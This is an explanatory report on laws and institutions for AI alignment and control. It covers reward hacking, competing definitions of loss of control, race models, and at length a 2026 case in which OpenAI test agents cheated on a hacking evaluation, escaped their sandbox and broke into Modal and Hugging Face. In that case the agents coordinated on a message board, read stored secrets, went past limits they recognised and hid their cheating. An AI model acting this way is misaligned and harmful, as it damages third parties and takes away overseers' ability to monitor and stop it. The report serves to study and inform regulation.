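# International institutions and national laws for AI alignment, and whether they reduce the risk of losing control

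## Alignment, control and the kinds of law involved

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. Control is people's ability to direct, restrict and switch off a system, however it behaves. National parliaments, US state legislatures and international organisations have begun to write rules about both, partly because some researchers fear that people could lose control of very capable systems and fail to regain it. Understanding these rules requires some knowledge of how companies build the systems and what different kinds of law can do.

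### How training can produce a goal nobody chose

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Lawmakers need a more precise test than "most capable", so statutes usually identify these models by the developer's revenue, the cost of training, or a compute threshold. A compute threshold is the amount of training computation, counted in operations (FLOP), above which a rule applies. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026).

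A model by itself only turns inputs into outputs. Companies combine it with other software to make a system that people can use. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that uses the model GPT-5. When the added software lets the model plan, use tools such as a browser or a code environment, and take many steps towards a goal, the result is an AI agent. An agent can change things in the world before anyone has read its output.

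Developers train a frontier model to behave as it does, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. The model is a network of adjustable numbers called weights. In pre-training, the developer feeds it large amounts of text and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights in response to its errors. Post-training then adjusts them further, often through reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, a scoring procedure rewards some and penalises others, and the algorithm changes the weights to make the rewarded kinds of answer more likely. The score may come from people who compare answers or, for mathematics and programming, it can come from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests.

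The score only approximates what the developer wants, so a system can score well without doing what the developer wants. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, feedback from human evaluators made systems better at convincing those evaluators that an answer was correct, but no better at giving correct answers. Researchers call the use of a faulty measure goal misspecification, and the exploitation of it reward hacking. Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023) add in their survey *AI Alignment* that human raters are inconsistent and biased and struggle to judge complex work, so their approval is a poor measure of quality on the hardest tasks.

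Even a perfect score would leave a second problem. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game, and throughout training the coin lay in the same place. When they moved it, the agent ignored the coin and went to the old spot. "Collect the coin" and "reach that spot" had earned identical rewards, so nothing in training could favour one over the other. The agent kept its skill at the game and applied it to the wrong goal, a failure that researchers call goal misgeneralisation. ("Goal" is shorthand here for a pattern in behaviour. It implies nothing about consciousness.)

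The reward problem appears in current models. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave frontier models hard programming problems in an environment secured so that the answers could not leak. Nearly every model tried to find the answer anyway. Models searched the project's history for the published fix, inspected the stored files behind that history, and searched the file system for a newer copy of the code or for hidden tests. Gui attributes this to earlier training environments that did leak their answers, so models were rewarded for looking. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives a more pessimistic explanation, that such behaviour results from optimising a capable model on any proxy for the intended goal, whatever the particular training choices.

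If Gui is right, better-built training environments would remove much of the problem, and lawmakers could require them. On the structural account, though, the problem would return in another form. Neither study settles whether a model is misaligned in the full sense, meaning that it consistently pursues a goal that conflicts with what its developers or users intend. A model that searches for an answer key may do so only on hard tests.

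### Aligned with what?

An AI system could follow a person's intentions, the law or a set of values. Suppose a moneylender tells an AI agent to sign up as many borrowers as it can this month, and makes clear that he won't mind a few lies about the interest rate. An agent with *intent alignment* tries to do what the person it acts for intends, so it advertises a false rate. A *law-following* agent advertises the true rate because lying about it is fraud, but it may well send the offer to people who lost their jobs last week if the law allows that. An agent with *value alignment* acts in accordance with a stated set of values, whoever instructs it. If those values include not profiting from people in distress, it doesn't send the offer to the newly unemployed. A misaligned agent that learned in training to increase the number of sign-ups might invent borrowers.

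Instructions always leave something out, a problem that *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out computer scientists share with lawyers who deal with human agents. Values can fill the gaps, but researchers have not agreed on which ones to use. The usual candidates are honesty, harmlessness and helpfulness. *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2025) divides alignment more finely, into four levels (instruction, intention, preference and value), and only the value level requires a system to tell right from wrong.

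Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, divide alignment into a normative problem, how a system should act, and a technical one, how to make it act that way. They object that companies now settle much of the normative problem themselves, in alignment policies written with little public scrutiny. Law in a democracy at least comes from a public process, and they propose that AI systems obey it as a minimum standard, to which developers would add others.

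*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) raises the objection that an agent following the spirit of the law has to work out what each rule is for, which requires the value judgements that the appeal to law was meant to avoid. Following only the letter of the law leaves loopholes. The moneylender's agent would face this difficulty if a statute banned "unfair" lending. The objection has less force against precise rules, such as a fixed ceiling on interest, which leave the agent much less to decide.

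### Control can fail without alignment, and the reverse

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, a law article on states' duties to regulate AI, treat alignment and control as separate problems and cross them in a table. It concerns future systems far more powerful than today's. In simplified form:

| | Alignment solved | Alignment unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| **People keep control** | The system promotes human flourishing, and people can still correct it. | The system sometimes acts against human interests, but people can step in and change its behaviour. |
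| **People lose control** | Nobody can correct the system, but it acts for human welfare. | The system acts against human interests, and nobody can stop it. |

The coding models that Gui tested already resemble the top right square, because they did something their developers did not want inside an environment that people had set up and could close. The bottom left square could describe an AI system that runs inside a power grid or the financial system. Druzin and colleagues note that shutting down such a system could do enormous damage, so people would have lost much of their control over it even if it behaved perfectly. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) goes further and argues that people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI system gaining it.

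Druzin and colleagues rank an uncontrolled but aligned system above a controlled but misaligned one, because they see alignment as a failsafe if control is lost. That ranking is doubtful, because people who still have control can find and repair errors. Once they lose it, everything depends on the alignment having been right at the start and staying right, even though people disagree about which values the system should follow.

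Misalignment and loss of control are separate failures, but the first can lead to the second. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that stays switched on, keeps its goal unchanged and gathers resources. A sufficiently capable system with the wrong goal would therefore tend to resist correction. His argument is about hypothetical superintelligent systems, and it gives little basis for judging how capable a system must be before this tendency matters.

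According to Bengio and colleagues, a severe loss of control would require a system with the ability to undermine human control, a propensity to use that ability harmfully, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. Laws can target the propensity, which alignment work tries to reduce, or the opportunity, which can be limited by restricting the system's access and permissions. These restrictions can help even when alignment has failed.

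### What each legal instrument binds

Governments and companies have five main instruments for making such promises or demands, and they differ greatly in force.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The states that have joined it | Protest, suspension of the treaty by other parties, or a case before an international court if the states concerned have accepted its jurisdiction |
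| Non-binding declaration | Nobody, in law | Political embarrassment |
| Statute | People and companies within the legislature's reach | Depending on the statute: fines, court orders, lawsuits or prosecution |
| Technical standard | Nobody, until a statute or contract adopts it | Loss of a certificate or contract, or the penalties in the statute that adopts it |
| Voluntary commitment | As a rule nobody, in law; the company gives its word | Bad publicity, and sometimes a claim that the company deceived its customers or investors |

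The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation distinct from the European Union, adopted a Framework Convention on AI in May 2024. Druzin and colleagues describe it as the first legally binding international treaty on the risks of AI. Such a treaty usually binds companies only through the domestic law of the states that join it. At a summit in Britain in 2023, 28 countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration, which stresses international cooperation on AI safety but creates no legal duties.

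Statutes come at several levels. An EU regulation such as the AI Act applies directly in every member state. In the United States, both Congress and the states can legislate, and federal law can displace state law, a power called preemption. An American president can also issue executive orders, which mainly direct federal agencies. A successor can undo them, as the Trump administration did when it revoked President Biden's October 2023 order on AI.

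A statute may require a system to be "robust" and leave engineers on a standards committee to write the technical standard that specifies which tests count. Voluntary commitments include AI developers' safety frameworks, which are written policies on which risks a company tests for and what it does when a result crosses a threshold. A legislature can make such a policy legally binding by requiring companies to publish one and follow it.

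Three texts contain much the same provision for shutting down an AI system, but its legal force depends on the type of instrument. The AI Act requires the makers of "high-risk" systems to let human overseers halt those systems with a "stop" button or something similar, and companies that ignore this duty will face penalties once it takes effect. The AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, recommend mechanisms to override or decommission a system that behaves badly, but companies have no legal duty to follow them. A Californian bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to build in a full shutdown before they began training certain large models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

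None of the five instruments binds an AI system, because the law does not currently treat AI systems as actors with duties of their own. Kolt and colleagues therefore distinguish regulating the people who build and use AI from legal alignment, which means designing the system itself to follow the law. A legislature can connect the two by ordering developers to build systems that obey specified laws, but the developer would still bear the duty and the penalty.

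### The argument in five premises

The case for using law and international coordination against loss of control rests on five premises:

1. Misalignment can cause loss of control.
2. Competition leaves developers doing too little about it.
3. Law can state requirements that, if developers meet them, improve alignment or preserve control.
4. Governments can check compliance and enforce it.
5. Enough states take part in time.

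If all five hold, rules and coordination lower the risk but may not remove it. Each can be disputed. On misalignment, Bengio and colleagues report that some experts think even human extinction is plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never acquire the capabilities this would require or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour first. On competition, Druzin and colleagues compare developers and states to players in a prisoner's dilemma, where each has reason to race although all would gain from restraint. If customers and insurers already push companies to do enough safety work, that comparison fails and new law mostly adds cost.

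A statute can order a company to run tests, but not to use an alignment method that nobody has found. Bengio and colleagues consider it unclear whether current lines of research will suffice as systems grow more capable. Requirements that preserve control, such as limits on what an agent may access, depend less on a scientific breakthrough. Enforcement is easier while training needs vast computing resources, because few organisations have them, but Druzin and colleagues warn that the barriers to entry are falling fast.

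Some of the premises matter more than others. If too few states take part, national laws still apply to the companies within their reach, which may include some of the most important ones. But if governments cannot write a useful requirement into law, inspection and wide participation achieve nothing. The following sections test these premises, starting with what losing control of an AI system would mean in practice and in law.

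## What counts as loss of control

A law against losing control of AI has to specify which events count. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, count both a system that quickly copies itself out of its developer's reach and a gradual process in which people lose their influence to AI systems. Governments and scientists have defined loss of control differently. In July 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and whether OpenAI had "lost control" of them depends on the definition.

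### Six definitions

Two of the leading definitions come from scientific bodies. One is from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly. The Panel examined the Hugging Face case in its *Thematic Brief on AI Agents* in September 2026, and its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), gives the brief's definition. The other is in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

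The remaining four come from lawmakers and regulators. Companies can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act, and the code's safety chapter lists loss of control among the risks that signatories assess. California's SB 53, a 2025 statute on frontier models, makes some losses of control reportable, and New York's RAISE Act will do the same from January 2027. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025, is guidance rather than legislation.

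| Document | What counts | Must someone be hurt? |
|---|---|---|
| UN Panel's brief | People cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. | No |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | One or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. | No |
| EU code of practice | People lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. | No |
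| California's SB 53 | The statute leaves the term undefined, but makes a loss of control reportable if it injures or kills someone. | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as California. | Yes |
| China's Framework 2.0 | AI makes a sudden leap in intelligence, acquires resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with people for control. | No |

The word "reliably" makes the UN and EU definitions broad. Under them, a developer that could switch a system off only if someone happened to notice what the system was doing might have lost control. The Safety Report's definition is much narrower. The 2025 edition referred to systems with "no clear path to regaining control", wording that *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still uses. The 2026 edition replaced this with a test of how costly it would be to regain control. *AI Loss of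 Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the newer wording because it limits the term to catastrophic cases, which call for a different kind of emergency response. That makes sense for emergency planners, but a regulator who used the same definition would not be told about smaller failures.

Two American research organisations describe loss of control as a failure of human oversight. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) describes situations where oversight doesn't adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) describes models that depart so far from their authorised limits that a human operator can no longer prevent or constrain the results. On both accounts, a model that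 disobeys an instruction is still under control if the operator can contain what it does.

SB 53 takes a different approach because companies need to know when to file a report. Losing control of a frontier model is a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring also counts, even if nobody is injured, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and occurs outside an evaluation designed to provoke it. A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage, and in which a model does something such as evade the control of its developer or user.

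New York's legislature first passed a broader version of the RAISE Act. It would have covered a model acting on its own, without a user's request, whenever this gave demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. Amendments later brought its wording close to California's.

China's framework describes a hypothetical future in which AI becomes self-aware and seeks external power. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, quotes this passage and calls it a useful reference. But the centre's own definition starts from a system that fails to operate according to the objectives people intended, which is closer to what other researchers call misalignment. The framework's Chinese text also applies the word for loss of control, *shikong*, to the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, where the danger comes from people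 who misuse AI. Diplomats who agree to prevent "loss of control" may therefore have different events in mind.

### Deviation, bounded loss and strict loss

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes three grades of loss of control instead of a single definition that each event either meets or doesn't. It rates each event on two scales, severity (how many people the event affects and how badly) and persistence (how difficult it is to interrupt the harm).

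In a *deviation*, the lowest grade, the system departs from what people intended, but the harm is limited and people can correct it. In a *bounded loss of control*, the harm is severe, but people can still end it. In a *strict loss of control*, the harm is severe and people have no practical way to stop it. The Safety Report's definition covers strict losses and the bounded losses that are hardest to end, while the UN Panel's broader wording can also include deviations.

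IST's *AI Loss of Control Risk* uses a numbered scale. At Level 5, corrective measures no longer work, the harm is on a national scale and few options for containment remain. Because some options do remain, Level 5 might include cases that the Playbook would class as bounded.

Grading events by severity would let a legislature tailor its response, perhaps by requiring a short report for a deviation and allowing emergency powers for anything worse. Persistence is difficult to grade early, because nobody knows how hard an event is to stop until they have tried. A company that had to choose a grade in the first hours would mostly be guessing, and it would have an incentive to guess low.

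### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, to find out how dangerous the models could be. OpenAI (2026) said in its first disclosure that it ran the test without the safeguards that stop its public models from helping with attacks. The agents were supposed to work in a closed environment with no access to the open internet.

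Trouble began in training, before the Hugging Face breach. The timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) starts on 12 May, when an agent left a note for other agents on a shared internal service. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet. A team inside OpenAI noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who later handled the security response didn't know about the agents' message board or understand its significance. According to Constantin's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, and the staff on call allowed the evaluation to continue.

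On 4 July the agents' activity disabled the internal service. OpenAI's security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which unintentionally erased the message board. The evaluations then resumed, and by 8 July the agents had built a new board and returned to the internet.

The agents were looking for answers to the test. On 9 July, one of them broke into a customer's application at Modal, a cloud computing company, and between 10 and 13 July the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. Constantin reports that they ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, and that much of this took 13 hours. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in the period that investigators examined, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. About 700 of them took part in the attack,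 according to an outside investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, summarized in UNDEF's *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*.

Hugging Face recognised the attack before OpenAI did. Its AI tools detected the warning signs, and its staff closed the entry points, rebuilt the affected machines and reported the break-in to the police and other law enforcement agencies. On 16 July it made the attack public in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), still without knowing whose agents were responsible. It had recorded more than 17,000 events. Commercial AI models refused to help analyse them because the logs contained real attack commands, so Hugging Face used an openly available model on its own computers.

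Meanwhile, the agents had returned to OpenAI's network. They read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the tool that had raised the June alert, and gained administrator access to a research cluster. On 19 July, a security alert finally led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the evaluation runs. OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed the connection publicly on 21 July. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) notes that for several days OpenAI's employees did not know what their models were doing.

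According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, a prototype model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the intrusion. Agents running on a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it. Hugging Face found that the intruders had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but found no tampering with the public models or datasets on its site. Neither company reported any injuries.

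### Which definitions the case meets

The EU code also asks signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models, whether or not anyone has lost control. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* reports that two members of the US Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the week of OpenAI's disclosure. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, but it excludes structured testing.

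| Definition or trigger | Does the case meet it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| UN Panel's definition | Arguably, for about eleven days | From 8 to 19 July nobody directed the agents, and the repairs of early July had not held them. |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | No | The companies regained control within days, at a bearable cost. |
| EU code's definition | In part | OpenAI could not reliably direct the agents, but it could still shut the model down. |
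| EU code's reporting of cybersecurity breaches | On the facts, yes; in law, doubtful | The main model was for internal use only. |
| SB 53, loss of control | No | Neither company reported a death or injury. |
| SB 53, deception of the developer | Arguably | The agents hid their cheating, but the rise in catastrophic risk is open to dispute. |
| RAISE Act | No | It was not yet in force, and its injury requirement would have excluded the case as a loss of control. |
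| China's Framework 2.0 | No | The agents acquired outside resources, but did not become self-aware or compete with humanity for power. |
| *The Loss of Control Playbook* | Deviation | People could interrupt the harm, and it was not severe on a national scale. |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | Probably not | The agents were taking part in a structured test. |

The entry for the UN Panel's definition is the most debatable, because there was no failed attempt to stop the agents. On 27 June, OpenAI staff saw an alert and chose to continue. On 5 July, its engineers were repairing a broken service and didn't know they needed to contain a group of agents. The definition requires reliable control, and control that depends on someone understanding the problem in time is not reliable, even if OpenAI arguably had control throughout and didn't use it. The Panel, which uses the incident as an example,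 is more cautious and calls it one of the clearest real-world warnings so far of a possible route to loss of control.

SB 53's deception trigger has an exception for evaluations, but it probably wouldn't apply here because OpenAI didn't design ExploitGym to find out whether agents would deceive OpenAI. ExploitGym tests whether a model can break into software that the tester provides. The trigger also requires "materially increased catastrophic risk", which is harder to establish. Agents that can attack two companies' networks without human direction seem to raise the risk of something worse, though the actual damage was far below $1 billion.

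Constantin points out that the EU AI Act may not cover the prototype, because the Act's duties for general-purpose models mainly concern models that a company puts on the European market. This argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not an internal-only prototype, but Sol's agents had a smaller role.

The prototype's status and the exclusion in the AI Kill Switch Act both raise the problem of how the law should treat testing. Lawmakers have good reason to treat it differently, because researchers must be able to provoke dangerous behaviour in a closed environment without reporting every result as an emergency. The exclusion makes much less sense once the agents have left that environment. By 9 July they were on the systems of a company that had not agreed to take part in any test. A better-drafted exclusion would cover only what happens inside the test environment.

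The injury requirements in the American statutes also have a purpose, since a regulator who received a report of every misbehaving agent would learn little from them. But they mean that a case like this one, which attracted the attention of a UN scientific panel, need not have been reported as loss of control. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. Requiring reports only after someone is hurt makes those patterns harder to identify.

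### Can misalignment cause loss of control?

The first premise of the case for regulation is that misalignment can cause loss of control. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who co-chairs the UN Panel, names three conditions for this: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He says all three occurred together in a real system that summer. These conditions closely match the propensity, ability and opportunity in the Safety Report, which Bengio also led, so the two lists are not independent.

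A misaligned goal is the most contested of these conditions. The Panel's brief, which Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes at length, distinguishes misalignment from ordinary error. Greater competence reduces errors caused by a lack of knowledge, but it can make a misaligned system worse. The brief considers the Hugging Face agents misaligned because they worked together to cheat on an evaluation and conceal the evidence.

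OpenAI's findings mostly support that reading. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident were among those 198. Agents stuck on apparently impossible problems rarely gave up. Most had already obtained the correct answer by cheating, but they believed the grader would also check how they had found it. The grader did not check this, so days of intrusion did not raise their scores.

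The agents' written reasoning also shows that some of them had noticed the limits they were crossing. One wrote that the attack on Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and continued anyway. Another hesitated until a fellow agent posted "GO", which it treated as permission. Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. The group as a whole kept working towards something its developers had not asked for, although agents that behaved so differently arguably had no single goal. OpenAI found a likely source of the behaviour in training. During a training run that contributed to the prototype, the training process reinforced attempts to probe the environment for hidden files and evaluation code, and these attempts became more common. Gui's experiments with coding models had pointed to the same cause.

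The obvious objection is that this was bad security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or didn't act on, and IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) makes the same diagnosis in its title. Researchers cited in Constantin's *OpenAI Hugging Face hack* (2026) found the attack noisy, old-fashioned and stoppable. OpenAI largely concedes the point, though its wording varies. It wrote in its technical report that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in the accompanying blog post that they "should have".

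OpenAI's later tests strengthen the objection. The company already had a system that monitors models' written reasoning, but did not run it on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the current version of this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT can also reduce its tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI made these measurements itself, after the event, when it knew what to look for, so they probably overstate the safeguards' effectiveness. They still suggest that measures already available in July could have prevented most of the harm.

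Some critics distrust the story of an AI that went rogue. Johannes Klingebiel, a researcher at a German media lab, told Straight Arrow that this framing moves the blame from the company to the model. *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that many observers took it the same way. In Hindustan Times' *‘Primarily a PR story’*, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, calls it primarily a public-relations story that advertises how powerful OpenAI's technology is. Klingebiel and Thickstun both spoke before the August reports came out. OpenAI's motives for publicity aren't evidence of whether the events happened, and Hugging Face had disclosed the attack before anyone connected it with OpenAI. But the critics are right that people chose to remove the safeguards and let the test continue, and a law can hold those people responsible.

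Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, present the wider sceptical view in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to spread slowly through society, as electricity did, and they think people can stay in charge with familiar methods such as limited permissions, audits and fail-safes. They argue that a company wouldn't give a system power over anything important until it had proved reliable in less important tasks, so a dangerous tendency should be noticed early.

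The Hugging Face case partly supports their argument. The tendency was discovered early, the damage was small, and familiar security methods would have helped. But the agents gained their access by getting out of a test environment, before anyone had decided to trust them with anything or could begin to extend that trust gradually, so gradual deployment protects people only if the tests that precede it are secure.

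The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI accepts that the immediate lesson is that basic cybersecurity was neglected. Its brief lists failures in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response. The panel worries more that current training methods can produce agents that adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. Safeguards that work today may fail against agents that understand and plan around them, so stopping this incident doesn't show that people could stop the next one.

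This reply is correct but incomplete. Poor security is the third of Bengio's conditions, an environment that allows the goal, so the objection is compatible with his account. Better isolation would have contained the agents, but they would also have had no reason to get out if they had given up on impossible tasks. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company called the incident as much a failure of alignment as of security. One incident can't settle the real disagreement, which is about whether security can keep improving as fast as the agents do.

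The Panel estimates neither the probability nor the timing of a severe loss of control and doesn't predict that one will happen, but it doesn't treat that uncertainty as evidence of safety. It had to rely on what the two companies disclosed and on METR's inquiry, for which three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at the week from 7 to 13 July. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last. The Panel's earlier report found "no scientific guarantees" that agents will follow instructions, as Rudaw reported, but the lack of a guarantee is little evidence of how often they will disobey. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, today's systems sometimes use what ability they have to undermine control,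 but this evidence concerns separate component skills and doesn't show that any current system could cause a full loss of control.

A modest form of Premise 1 is therefore well supported, since misaligned agents did escape their developer's direction for a time and harm other companies. The claim that misalignment could lead to a strict loss of control is still an extrapolation. It is plausible if agents' capabilities improve faster than the methods for guarding them, and doubtful if ordinary defences keep up. Much depends on whether developers use the defences they have. OpenAI had built a monitoring system that could have raised the alarm, but had left it off for these tests.

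## Why competition may leave too little alignment work

OpenAI's failure to use its monitoring system may have been a simple mistake. The second premise of the case for regulation is the broader claim that competition leads developers to do less alignment and control work than they would if they could all decide together.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two reasons why competition may leave too little alignment work. Much of the harm from an AI system can fall on people outside the company that built it, so a company that pays for prevention gets only part of the benefit. A company that holds back a model for more testing may also lose customers to one that doesn't. Researchers have few direct measurements of these pressures and mostly study them with game theory, a way to work out what each player will do given what the others do.

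### The original race model

In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum μ, then chooses a level of safety precautions *s* from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins.

Only the winner's precautions affect what happens next. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. The team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

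Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. All *n* teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its precautions by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *se* more to it than losing, because the winner's AI works with probability *s* and the team values its own success *e* more than a rival's. The team therefore gains ε*se*/μ from the cut. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team wins, an expected loss of ε/*n*. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = μ/(*en*). This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team gains by changing its choice alone.

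The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero once μ reaches *en*. More teams raise the risk because each team wins less often and gives less weight to the danger it adds. More enmity raises it because losing hurts more. A larger μ lowers it, because ability then matters more than corner-cutting.

Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when teams know more. Putting μ = 2 into their formulas gives these risks of disaster:

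| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information about capabilities raises the risk because a team that knows it is weak has reason to take risks. When everyone knows all the capabilities, the leader's level of precautions is its lead over the second team divided by *e*, so the leader takes few precautions in a close race. However, if teams know only their own capability and μ is high, adding teams lowers the risk, because a weak team is then less likely to win.

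This result may not count against laws that make developers disclose their progress, because the teams choose their precautions only once and so can't reward each other's restraint. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Transparency helps these firms keep to a safe pace, because a firm that hides its internal AI models can build a large lead before its rival responds. Real developers resemble these firms more than they resemble the teams, because they release one AI model after another and watch each other closely.

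### Two developers, with invented numbers

A smaller example, with invented numbers, shows what a law would have to change. Two developers each choose to be careful or hasty. The chance of losing control is 5% if a careful developer wins and 30% if a hasty one wins. A hasty developer always beats a careful one, and two developers of the same kind each win half the time. Each developer values winning safely at 100, a rival's safe win at 40, and loss of control at 0.

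| Payoff to one developer | Rival is careful | Rival is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| **It is careful** | 66.5 | 28 |
| **It is hasty** | 70 | 49 |

If both developers are careful, 95% of cases end safely. In those cases each developer can expect the average of 100 and 40, which is 70, so its expected value overall is 66.5. If both are hasty, only 70% of cases end safely, and the expected value falls to 49. If only one is hasty, that developer can expect 70% of 100, which is 70, and the careful one can expect 70% of 40, which is 28.

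A developer gains 3.5 more from haste than from care if its rival is careful, and 21 more if its rival is hasty. Both developers therefore choose haste, although both would be better off if both were careful, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither can solve the problem by being careful alone, because it would lose to its hasty rival and the risk would remain 30%.

One solution is to penalize haste. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. An expected penalty of at least 3.5 sustains mutual care, because neither developer then gains by being hasty while the other is careful. One of at least 21 makes care the best choice in every case. If the regulator catches only half of all hasty developers, the fines must be twice these amounts.

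Mutual care could also become stable if the developers minded losing less. If each values a rival's safe win at 60, each gets 76 when both are careful, and a developer that turns hasty gets only 70. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the Armstrong model to a promise to share extraordinary profits, which could narrow the gap between winning and losing. In the invented example, the winner would need to give the loser only 5 of its 100 to make mutual care stable.

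Mutual care also becomes stable again if both developers believe that haste carries a risk of at least 33.5%, because haste against a careful rival is then worth no more than 66.5. A scientific assessment that both trust might create this belief.

But mutual haste also remains stable when developers value a rival's win at 60 or believe that haste carries a 33.5% risk. In the first case, two hasty developers get 56 each, and either would get only 42 by turning careful alone. Each would prefer mutual care but needs to trust the other to choose it, and only the penalty of 21 removes that need.

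Some developers describe their situation similarly. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recall a discussion at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of this problem, two firms that trust each other too little race until disaster strikes, even when both would rather stop.

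### Spending safety on speed

Better alignment techniques may not reduce the need for coordination, because of risk compensation, the tendency to take more risk when an activity becomes safer. Modeling Cooperation, a group that studies AI competition, built an interactive version of a model by Robert Trager and four colleagues in which companies trade safety against performance. In the model, a safety breakthrough makes a system of any given performance safer. It also makes a more powerful system less dangerous to build, so companies may build that one to beat their rivals. In some cases the added risk cancels the entire safety gain.

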